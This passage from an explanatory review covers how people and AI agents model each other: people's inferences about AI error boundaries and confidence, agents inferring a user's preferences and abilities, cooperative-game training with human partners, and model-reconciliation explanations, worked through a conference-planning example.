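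In the review task, people with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the AI. Surprisingly, the improvement came from the ordinary items. Having learned where the AI was weak, people seem to have relied on it more elsewhere. Descriptions did not change overall accuracy on the satellite images, which people classified with about 90% accuracy unaided. On the birds, people with descriptions did better than either people or the AI alone. One weak group was two similar woodpeckers. People could tell them apart without help, did worse when they saw only the AI's answers, and recovered when they also read a description of the AI's weakness.

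The woodpecker results are the best evidence that the descriptions themselves helped. The overall accuracy of people given descriptions differed significantly from that of people working alone, but never from that of people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. The researchers had told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 items. The descriptions therefore partly corrected a false impression the experiment had created, and they might help less where the stated accuracy is correct. They had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in how people used it.

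### How people generalise from successes and failures

Without a description, people have to infer the boundary from the answers they happen to have seen. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied these inferences with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a person's score on a set of questions as a noisy function of ability minus difficulty, $a_i - d_j$. They applied it to people's guesses about someone else's scores to estimate the abilities people attributed to others.

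In one experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the AIs and the people for accuracy on each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI by 3.0. Feedback quickly reduced the difference, but after 16 sets people still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

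People also misjudged the AI's ability on particular topics, which matters for the error boundary. They noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to rise and fall together much more than a human's. When a weak AI disappointed them in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two they had already underestimated. A manager who reasons like this would doubt the prices too after one wrong accessibility claim.

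Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed why such inferences can matter more than a system's ability. People decide which questions to give a language model, so its performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where $t$ is 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is the share of the user's questions that $x$ makes up. Improving the model raises $t$, but it can also change $h$ for the worse. Imagine a model that can do arithmetic and nothing else, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon discovers the limits of the arithmetic model and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Impressed by the other model's calculus, she gives it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, and it gets a third of them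 wrong. It makes more errors in use even though it can answer everything the arithmetic model can.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did generalise, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to predict. In its predictions, wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones (46% against 32%). Many of the inferences were reasonable but false. One model solved a problem about consumer spending and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question.

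The researchers then compared eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the answers. GPT-4, the most capable, scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. It also scored best at a threshold of 90%, close to the 87.5% that the manager should require before accepting a fact about a venue. It came last at 99%, but the scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they rest on beliefs that the small model predicted. The ranking depends on these eight language models, which are now old, but the argument about $h$ and $t$ doesn't.

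People also seem to assume that what is hard for them is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found this with mathematics questions. Their result seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, in which people who had struggled with a set of questions lowered their estimates of other people's performance much more than their estimates of an AI's. Perhaps people expect a computer to recall facts easily but still struggle with difficult mathematics.

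The assumption that AI struggles with the same questions people find hard is sometimes right. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models tried to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They did worse on the questions that human experts rated as harder, while the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. An expert's sense of difficulty may therefore be a useful first guess at where a model will make mistakes in her own field, even if other people's sense of difficulty misleads them elsewhere.

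People can underrate AI as well as overrate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that overestimates are common in professional work and hard to eliminate, because users cannot observe an AI's true capability directly. But it also cites evidence that people underrate algorithms. People turned against algorithmic forecasters after watching them perform, even when the algorithms beat a human forecaster. In studies that included more than 56,000 people in the field, consumers discounted algorithms' advice on tasks they considered subjective. Whether people overrate or underrate AI seems to depend on the task and on what they have just seen.

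### Confidence as a guide to errors

A manager who relies on how confident the agent sounds, instead of making these inferences, may overestimate its accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that users overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations raise users' confidence without making the answers more accurate. In a university summary of the research (UC Irvine, 2025), Mark Steyvers distinguishes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. The discrimination gap concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Better explanations can narrow both gaps.

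The manager could also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) put this question to a range of language models. All of them were overconfident, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Suppose the agent gives itself a 99% chance of being right about a price and 90% about a lift. The second figure is far too high, but the manager can still use the ranking to decide what to check.

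Several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models, but not all, became more realistic after failing. If an agent does not adjust in this way, its message at noon that the conference is on track may be weaker evidence than its forecast that morning.

### What the AI is trying to do

If the agent books the business park, it may have misread the railway timetable, or it may be minimising cost. Checking its facts would help the manager only in the first case, so she also needs some idea of its objective.

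People tend to assume that an AI has human objectives. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants faced a series of decision problems and also predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. The manager thinks it sensible to pay more for a hall near the station, so she may assume that the agent would do the same. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors may choose more or less as people do, but a person who predicts an AI's choices from her own will be right only where the two agree.

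### What it will do unasked

An agent that works for hours takes many steps its user didn't request, and she has to anticipate them when she writes the instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers with long experience of such tools to brief a new team member on a project lasting several months. Each wrote one brief for a human colleague and another for an AI. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for a colleague. People gave a colleague the goal and room to explore, but specified outputs, sources and when to stop and report for the AI.

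In interviews, participants described the beliefs behind the difference. They expected the AI to follow instructions literally, without grasping their purpose. One feared that if he just told it to use a database, it would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Participants also expected the AI to keep going when it should pause. One assumed that it would "steamroll right ahead", and others expected it to commit to one reading of an ambiguous request. They therefore required the AI to send daily reports and to wait for approval at certain points. Several also wanted these pauses so that they could keep up with its work.

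The study shows what experienced users believe, but not whether they are right. Participants wrote the briefs from past experience and did not run them. They had in mind AI that used the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. If newer agents pause more sensibly, a user who still expects them to push ahead without pausing will, like the manager after the update, keep making checks that find nothing.

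Long tasks also give the manager few chances to learn when the agent will act without asking. The worker who learned about Marvin's small circles needed about 45 rounds, with feedback after each one. A manager who organises one conference a year may see only a few occasions when the agent could have paid a deposit without asking. If it asked each time because the sums were above some limit she doesn't know about, she will reasonably conclude that it always asks, and she will learn otherwise only when it pays a smaller deposit without asking.

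## What the AI must know about the person

An agent that pays a small deposit without asking is guessing that the manager would rather risk the money than answer another message. To guess well, it needs to represent her goals and preferences, such as her willingness to pay more for a hall near the station. It also needs to represent her beliefs about the task, including false ones, because if she wrongly thinks the €45,000 covers catering, she won't order any. It needs to represent her abilities too, since she can judge a room by walking through it but can't compare forty contracts in an afternoon. Finally, it needs to predict what she will do next, such as ring the speaker before lunch.

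The forecast usually depends on the rest, but an agent can also make it from the person's habits alone. If the manager called the speaker first at each of her last ten events, the agent can predict that she will do so again without knowing why. The prediction fails when the reason disappears, for instance at an event with no keynote speaker.

An agent can learn about a person by watching what she does or by asking her. Both sources can mislead it.

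### Inferring a preference from a choice

Suppose the agent gives even odds to "prefers cheap" and "prefers central". It proposes a college twenty kilometres out of town, at a low price, and the manager turns it down. The agent assumes that a manager who puts price first would reject such a venue with probability 0.2, perhaps because she dislikes the rooms. A manager who puts location first would reject it with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

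$$\frac{P(\text{central}\mid\text{reject})}{P(\text{cheap}\mid\text{reject})}=\frac{P(\text{central})}{P(\text{cheap})}\times\frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{central})}{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{cheap})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}=4.$$

The odds are now 4 to 1 that she prefers a central venue, which is a probability of 80%. (Inverse reinforcement learning extends this kind of inference to long sequences of actions and whole objectives, and some theories of value alignment build on it.)

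The calculation assumes that the manager knew what she was rejecting. A train runs from the central station to the college every ten minutes, but she thinks there are no trains. Most of her guests come by train, so she might well refuse the college even if she puts price first. Suppose that, with this false belief, she rejects the college with probability 0.6 if she puts price first and 0.9 if she puts location first. The agent cannot see what she believes, so if it considers the true and the false belief equally likely, it has to average the two cases.

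| What the manager believes | Rejects if price comes first | Rejects if location comes first | Odds for "prefers central" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains run to the college | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 |
| No trains run there | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 |
| The agent is unsure which | 0.4 | 0.85 | about 2.1 to 1 |

The rejection is also evidence about her belief. It raises the probability that she is wrong about the trains from 50% to 60%.

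An agent that ignores the manager's beliefs can become very confident in the wrong preference. If she rejects three out-of-town venues because she wrongly thinks none has a station, the agent will put the odds at 64 to 1 for "prefers central". Telling her about the trains is far more informative than proposing a fourth venue. Anyone who would refuse the college with a rail link would presumably refuse it without one, so if she still says no, the odds are 4 to 1 for "prefers central". A manager who held the false belief would change her mind with probability 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if she puts price first, and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 if she puts location first, so a change of mind makes the odds 4 to 1 for "prefers cheap".

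### Agents that practise with copies of themselves

The probabilities in the example come from a model of how people choose. The easiest source for that model is the agent itself. In self-play, an AI learns a game by repeatedly playing it with copies of itself, which has produced programs that can compete with experts at Go and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works less well for cooperation. In a contest, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In the paper's example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when the human blunders. In a cooperative game, the agent heads for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but the human makes the wrong move and they end up with 1, the worst result available.

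To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained a neural network on some of these games to imitate the players. One agent learned to play alongside this imitation. A second learned by self-play, and a third trained in a group of three agents that were all learning at once.

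The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with agents of their own type, but much worse with a second model of human play, which the researchers had trained on the remaining games. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against the self-play agent, p < .01 against the group-trained agent). This analysis left out 41 games, mostly because the human players had just watched the agent or got in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

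The self-play agent in effect expected people to act as it did. In one kitchen it used only the top pot, whereas people used both, so it would wait for its partner to serve soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen it expected everyone to go round in the same direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People partly made up for this by learning the agent's fixed routes and keeping clear of them. The researchers suggest this is why the difference between agents was smaller with real people than with imitations of them.

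### What later methods changed

Recording people in every new kitchen is slow, and the imitations were poor in two of the five. Many later methods instead train the agent with a wide variety of artificial partners. If $S(\pi,\rho)$ is the score that agent $\pi$ can expect with partner $\rho$, self-play maximises $S(\pi,\pi)$, while the newer methods maximise the average of $S(\pi,\rho)$ over a pool of partners. Fictitious co-play, an influential example, fills the pool with agents from separate training runs, including copies saved early, midway and late in training, so the agent practises with beginners as well as experts.

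The partners in a training pool differ in skill and habits, but they may not differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner in the pool learned to cook onions. When a human player who disliked onions started on tomato soup, the agent spoiled the plan. It had learned to cope with many ways of pursuing its own goal but could not represent a different goal.

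Other researchers varied conventions, the arbitrary habits that partners settle on. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with an agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) than people average with an expert human partner. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) identifies its partner's type of strategy during play and adjusts to it. The method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) achieved the best scores with real people in all five original kitchens, with fewer collisions, while earlier methods had done well only in some.

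*PopGen* (2026) shows in detail what adapting looks like, though with simulated partners. With a partner that served soup but never fetched an onion, the newer agent put about five onions in the pot per game, while a self-play agent put in none. With a partner that only filled the pot, the self-play agent picked up 22 dishes per game but served no soup. The newer agent did only a little better with this partner, serving fewer than one soup per game.

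Carroll and colleagues suspected that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general habits, closer to those of people. They were partly right. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jha and colleagues in which self-play across many kitchens produced agents that cooperated well with people. But when Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a simple foraging game with an unfamiliar partner and layout, an agent trained this way earned only about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners.

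The researchers' own agent practises with varied partners in varied kitchens and also learns to predict the game's next state. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to anticipate the partner's actions. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, it outscored five other methods, although four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Players also rated it the most adaptable. The researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, so the agent had learned something about skill without being given labels for it.

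These results weaken one lesson of the 2019 experiments, since an AI does not seem to need recordings of people to cooperate well with them if its practice partners vary enough. The results are less informative about preferences. The score in *Overcooked* defines the goal for both players, except when a player happens to prefer tomatoes, while the manager's agent has to find out what she wants as it works.

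### Estimating what the person is good at

The manager's own opinion of her abilities may not help the agent much. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked people to use facts such as age and occupation to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In a small preliminary study, people's confidence in their answers had no statistical relation to their accuracy. If the agent asks the manager how well she judges caterers, it learns about her model of herself, $M^H$, while her actual skill belongs to $M^*$.

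Ma and colleagues estimated ability from behaviour instead. Each participant judged 20 cases alone. Software turned the answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could then correct. For each new case, the system found the $N=10$ most similar cases with known answers, applied the person's rules to them and checked how often the rules were right:

$$\text{chance of being right}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i c_i+(1-w_i)\tfrac{1}{2}\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{2}{2+d_i}.$$

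Here $c_i$ is 1 if the rules give the right answer for similar case $i$ and 0 if not, and $d_i$ is that case's distance from the new one. An identical case has full weight. At a distance of 2 the weight is one half, so a right answer contributes 0.75 and a wrong one 0.25. A very distant case contributes about 0.5, the same as a coin toss. In a test with 30 people, each person's average estimate correlated moderately with their real accuracy (r = .48).

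The main experiment, with 289 people, compared several ways of using the estimates.

| Condition | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% |
| Person alone | 72.1% |
| Person sees the AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Person also sees both parties' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Person answers first whenever she is more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| AI withholds its answer whenever the person is more likely to be right | 75.4% |

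Telling people how confident the AI was did not help, probably because they also needed to know whether they could do better themselves. Only the version in which the person answered first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = .027), though the other two came close to significance (p = .078 for each). Among people who were shown the estimates of their own performance, about a quarter doubted them and a similar share ignored them. One objected that the AI "did not actually know about me".

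When a person and an AI can split the work, estimates of ability can decide who does what. In *Interaction of Thoughts*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 40 volunteers work with an AI to label pictures distorted by blur, noise, rotation and other effects. The person listed the kinds of picture that the AI should hand over, and the AI made its own list from its record of successes and failures. The system then merged the two lists. If the person listed pictures that were both blurred and rotated, and the AI listed pictures that were both blurred and noisy, one merging rule kept the common feature and recommended all blurred pictures for the person. If the entries had nothing in common, the system used the person's.

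Teams were more accurate with the merged list than with the person's list alone. They also spent over 30% less time per picture than people working alone, and nearly 25% less than people who saw the AI's labels but had no list. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain, although He and colleagues checked in a pilot study that its effect was negligible. They also fixed the AI's accuracy for each kind of picture, which made its record unusually dependable. A conference agent that had never handled a visa application would have no record of its accuracy on that task to use in the negotiation.

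### How well language models read a collaborator

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people, so it might be able to infer what a collaborator is thinking without special training for that task. Testing this requires a record of what the collaborator was thinking. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected such a record from 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, an exercise in which a guide describes a route and a follower, who cannot see it, draws it on another map. The pairs communicated by text. At three points during the task, participants briefly said what they were thinking. Afterwards they explained each of their actions, 2,987 in all. They also chose labels for the state of the team's goal ("clear on what to do"), the partner's intent ("understood and aligned") and their own reasoning ("repairing mistake or misunderstanding").

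The researchers then asked language models to predict a participant's next labels from the conversation so far, the earlier labels and a short participant profile. The table gives the share of correct predictions. Its first two columns cover four general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the last covers a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training on part of the data.

| | General models, guides | General models, followers | Small trained model, followers |
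|---|---|---|---|
| Team's goal | 35–56% | 64–75% | 81–88% |
| Partner's intent | 34–58% | 67–76% | 84% |
| Own reasoning | 23–32% | 52–60% | 65–70% |

A person's own reasoning was hardest for models to predict, probably because people seldom state it. Guides' reasoning was harder to predict than followers', which depends more directly on instructions in the chat. This is a problem for agents because the person managing an agent usually gives the instructions, as a guide does.

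Even the better scores are less impressive than they look. In the test sessions, "understood and aligned" made up about 65% of the labels for the partner's intent. If guides and followers used the labels in similar proportions, a program that always gave this answer would have done nearly as well on followers as the general models. The models also saw the participants' earlier labels, which an agent in real use would not have. The small model's success with followers is encouraging, but it did no better than the others with guides, and a larger model with the same training did worse with followers. Newer models may do better.

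The true labels also helped surprisingly little when GPT-5.5 predicted whether a follower would next write, draw or erase something, raising its accuracy by only about two percentage points, to around 60%. The labels record what people believed about each other, and those beliefs could be wrong. Participants reported closer agreement when the guide could watch the follower draw, but these pairs drew the route no more accurately than the others (65% against 67%).

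### Asking

The manager could have cleared up the matter of the college in one sentence if the agent had asked why she rejected it, though whether a question is worth the interruption is a separate decision. Asking matters most when a person wants to change how she acts, because her past behaviour is then misleading. In *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Pei-Yu Chen (2026) studied this situation in software that supports healthy habits. Chen uses "alignment dialogue", a much narrower term than value alignment, to mean a conversation that brings the software's support into line with what the user needs or wants, often after the user has departed from a plan.

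In the first study, 13 people in two focus groups read scripted dialogues. Most disliked the versions in which the software kept probing for the values behind a decision, which they found annoying. When the software mentioned a user's values, even approvingly, some heard sarcasm or passive aggression. Participants also said they felt judged, and they seem to have taken the software's requests for an explanation as demands for a justification.

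In a larger experiment, 234 people discussed one of their own likely lapses with a chatbot. Some answered four open questions, such as "Why is it important to you?" Others answered three focused open questions about the social situation, the circumstances and their personal values. The rest chose from lists of answers to the same three questions. Participants then rated the conversation and how completely a summary captured their reasons.

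| | Why-questions | Focused open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of reasons (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Experience of the dialogue (out of 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

Both focused open questions and why-questions produced fuller accounts than multiple choice. The why-questions made the conversation worse, which Chen attributes to the extra time and thought they demand. They also soon yielded little new information, and only 27% of answers to the fourth why-question contained anything new. On these figures, the focused open questions were the best compromise, although people without a university degree rated them slightly below the alternatives.

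The experiment did not confirm that probing causes more guilt, as neither shame nor guilt differed significantly between the three versions. People who answered the why-questions did report less pride in their efforts. Every version asked about a lapse, so the comparison cannot show whether being questioned at all makes people feel worse. The chatbot also followed a fixed script. A language model could respond to what the person had just said, which might make the same questions feel less like an interrogation.

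Chen suggests combining the formats by listing likely answers and leaving room to add something. After the manager rejects the college, the agent might ask, "Was it the distance, the rooms or something else?" She can answer in a word or write that there are no trains, a reason the agent would not have listed.

### Stored profiles and privacy

The agent has to store what it learns about a person if it is to use it next year. Chen's prototype turns a user's answers into short statements that link the person to goals, values and obstacles, and stores them with health data such as blood sugar. It can then suggest a walk with the family to someone who would never go to a gym. Five healthcare experts considered a related proposal for software that would summarise such conversations for clinicians. They thought it could save time in consultations, but worried about privacy and whether patients would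 know what happened to their data.

Inference makes the privacy problem worse, because a profile can contain things the person never disclosed. Suppose the manager refuses early flights, keeps every Thursday free and asks each venue about lifts. An agent might conclude that she is ill, which she has told nobody at work, and her employer may be able to read the agent's records. To plan the conference, the agent needs to know only that she won't fly early and is busy on Thursdays. It can store those restrictions and lose very little by not storing a guess about the reason.

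People can correct a profile only if they can read it. Zhang and colleagues could recover a partner's skill from the internal state of their *Overcooked* agent, but the partner could not have looked it up or disputed it. People could inspect the rules in the income experiment, but the format mattered. Ma and colleagues first showed people their own decision-making as a branching tree diagram, which seven out of ten said did not represent how they decided. A plain list of rules worked better.

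Editing a profile does not guarantee that it becomes more accurate. After participants revised their rules, the rules predicted 80.7% of their later decisions, compared with 77.5% before, a difference that could be due to chance. But those rules came from 20 recent answers, so there may have been little to fix. A profile that an agent has built over several years is likely to contain more mistakes, and the person will find them more easily if each entry includes its source. The manager has little basis for correcting "Prefers central venues", but if the entry adds "inferred from her rejection of the college on 3 March", she can explain that she rejected it because she thought there were no trains.

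## Correcting each other's models by explanation and action

The manager can correct the agent's model of her if she can read it. Her own model of what the agent knows, can do and wants, $M^R_h$, may also need correcting. The agent chooses the plan that is best in its own model, $M^R$, but she judges that plan by $M^R_h$, so a good plan can look like a mistake to her.

Suppose she has learned that the agent looks for the lowest total cost, so she expects it to book the hotel in the business park. It books the central hall for €15,000 more because the hotel is closed for renovation in both weeks. She doesn't know about the closure, so she may cancel the booking or stop trusting the agent with money. To prevent this, the agent needs a second-order model of what she expects from it. It can then change her model, for instance by explaining its choice, or choose behaviour that fits the model she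 already has. Zahedi and colleagues call these model communication and model following.

### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treated explanation as a search problem. They objected that AI systems had mostly justified their plans in terms of their own models, which explains little to a listener whose model is different. Model reconciliation means changing one party's model just enough for the other's behaviour to make sense in it.

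The search has three inputs: the AI's model $M^R$, the person's model of the AI $M^R_h$, and a plan $\pi^*$ that is the cheapest in $M^R$. Each model is a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action costs, requires and changes. An explanation $E$ is a set of corrections to the person's list. Each correction adds a fact from the AI's list or removes one that is not on it. If $C(\pi,M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, the AI looks for the smallest $E$ that satisfies

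$$C(\pi^*,\,M^R_h+E)=\min_{\pi}\,C(\pi,\,M^R_h+E).$$

Once the person accepts these corrections, no other plan looks better to her than the AI's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the same search could produce convenient falsehoods if corrections did not have to come from the AI's own list.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this thinks the robot is wasting a step. Her model lacks three facts, but the robot needs to tell her only that driving requires a tucked arm.

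The conference example works the same way. Suppose a museum is a third possible venue, and the manager's model differs from the agent's in five facts. The table shows the cost of each venue in her model after each correction.

| Correction to the manager's model | Hotel | Museum | Hall | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €30,000 | €50,000 | €47,000 | Hotel |
| The hotel charges €4,000 for parking | €34,000 | €50,000 | €47,000 | Hotel |
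| The hall's price includes €2,000 of sound equipment | €30,000 | €50,000 | €45,000 | Hotel |
| The museum has cut its price by €10,000 | €30,000 | €40,000 | €47,000 | Hotel |
| The museum charges €8,000 for security | €30,000 | €58,000 | €47,000 | Hotel |
| The hotel is closed in both weeks | – | €50,000 | €47,000 | Hall |
| All five | – | €48,000 | €45,000 | Hall |

The search starts from her model as it stands, tries each correction alone, then each pair, and stops at the first model in which the hall is cheapest. There are 32 combinations of corrections, but the search needs at most six checks. It outputs one sentence, "The hotel is closed in both weeks." The other four corrections together would not explain the booking, because the hotel would still be cheapest at €34,000.

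A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. If the manager later hears about the museum's lower price but not its security charge, she will think it costs €40,000 and that the agent should have booked it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here has two facts, the closure and the security charge. The agent should give both if she is likely to read the museum's advertisements.

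### What the search costs

Each check is a planning problem, because the AI has to show that no better plan exists in the corrected model. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' block-stacking problems, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three facts and 6,850 seconds, almost two hours, when they differed in ten.

*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) places the problem in the complexity class $\Sigma^p_2$, which computer scientists presume to be harder than NP. The problem involves one hard search inside another, since the AI must find a set of corrections under which every plan better than its own fails. Sreedharan and Bercher made 100 test problems by changing five facts at random in standard planning tasks. The shortest explanations averaged between 1 and 3.6 corrections, depending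 on the task. A simple search that tried the smallest explanations first solved all 100 problems, with average times of 2 to 50 seconds across the tasks. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute its success to the explanations being short, which let the search stop before it reached most of the combinations.

### Whether people explain this way

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their scenario, a robot inside a damaged building knew which corridors were blocked, while a commander outside had an old map. In the first study, 22 students played the robot and justified 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Most students who only had to show that a route was valid and the best available marked every difference between the maps. When the researchers also asked for as little information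 as possible, most gave the minimal explanation.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly. The analysis left out people who had not asked, so it cannot show how much the explanations improved judgement. People can evidently produce and use minimal explanations, but they do not give them by default, at least when the full list of differences is short.

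Actions can correct a model without any explanation. Some students left out facts that the commander could learn by watching. For example, if the robot comes through a corridor marked as blocked, the commander can infer that the rubble is gone.

### Doing what the person expects

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) distinguishes several ways behaviour can make sense to an observer. Behaviour is explicable if it matches what the observer expects of the AI in a given task. It is legible if it reveals the AI's goal.

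An explicable plan spares the person an explanation but may be worse by the AI's own reckoning. If the hotel were open but charged €20,000 for parking, booking it to avoid surprising the manager would waste €5,000 to save her one sentence. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the AI weigh the two costs as it plans. It chooses a plan $\pi$ and an explanation $E$ that minimise

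$$|E|+\alpha\,\bigl[C(\pi,M^R)-C^*\bigr],$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections, $C^*$ is the cost of the AI's best plan and $\alpha$ is the weight on each unit of extra cost. The plan must work in the AI's model and be the best one in the person's corrected model.

The 2018 study used such plans in the damaged building. The table gives their average explanation lengths and costs.

| Robot's plan | Corrections to explain | Cost to the robot |
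|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the commander's model | 0 | 16 |

If we treat these averages as a single problem, the three plans score 2.5, $1+3\alpha$ and $10.5\alpha$. The robot should take its own best route and explain it if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, take the expected route if $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, and choose the compromise in between. A robot with a weak radio link would have a low $\alpha$, because each message is hard to send.

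A compromise can also help after a software update. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot that has just acquired complex new manoeuvres. It could reveal a few at a time and otherwise keep to its old routines, giving its user time to update their mental model. This might have helped the workers who had to relearn Marvin's error boundary after an update.

The formula leaves out the person's effort in checking a plan. Participants in the 2018 study still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot took the route that was best on their own map. This was reasonable because a right judgement earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. If an explanation removes all doubt, it is worth requesting for anyone less than about 93% sure of their answer, and people cannot always be that sure they have found the shortest route on a map.

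Explicable behaviour also leaves false models uncorrected. For example, when the business park was full, the cost-minimising agent booked the hall that the manager wanted.

### Showing the goal early

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, studied a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. If the hand goes straight for the green object, its motion is what they call predictable, meaning that it matches what an observer would expect if she knew the goal. But for much of the way, the hand could equally be reaching for the red object. If it first swings away from the red object, its path is less efficient but more legible, meaning that the observer can infer the goal quickly and confidently.

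The robot models her inference with Bayes' rule,

$$P(G\mid\xi)\propto P(\xi\mid G)\,P(G),$$

where $G$ is a possible goal and $\xi$ is the part of the movement she has seen. It assumes that she considers an inefficient path towards a goal less likely, and it chooses a movement that makes the true goal stand out early. The agent made the same kind of inference about the manager when she rejected the college, but here the person is the one drawing conclusions.

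In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, a robot often had to move somewhat oddly to convey its goal, but too much exaggeration confused people and made them less confident about what it was doing. The researchers therefore limited how far the robot's path could stray from the expected one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues later found that people worked more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably, and that motion planned only to get the job done could harm coordination.

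An agent that works through email can also make its goal legible. If it has to contact forty venues and the order doesn't affect the result, it could start with those beside the station. Suppose the manager thinks an agent that cares about trains would start this way with probability 0.6, and one that cares only about price with probability 0.1. After a few emails, the odds that the agent cares about trains rather than only price rise sixfold. If the agent has the wrong goal and starts with the cheapest venues, she can notice just as quickly and correct it before it affects the result.

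### When the person knows better

Model reconciliation in its basic form corrects only the person. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) explicitly assumes that the AI's description of the problem is correct and complete, while the person's can contain errors or omissions. The paper defends this assumption as reasonable from the explaining agent's point of view.

This assumption is risky for the conference. Suppose the agent took the closure from an old notice, and the hotel has since told the manager by phone that the renovation is off. The agent's explanation would replace a true belief with a false one. If she accepted it, the booking would make sense to her and the reconciliation would have succeeded by its own standard, but the hall would cost €11,000 more than the hotel with parking.

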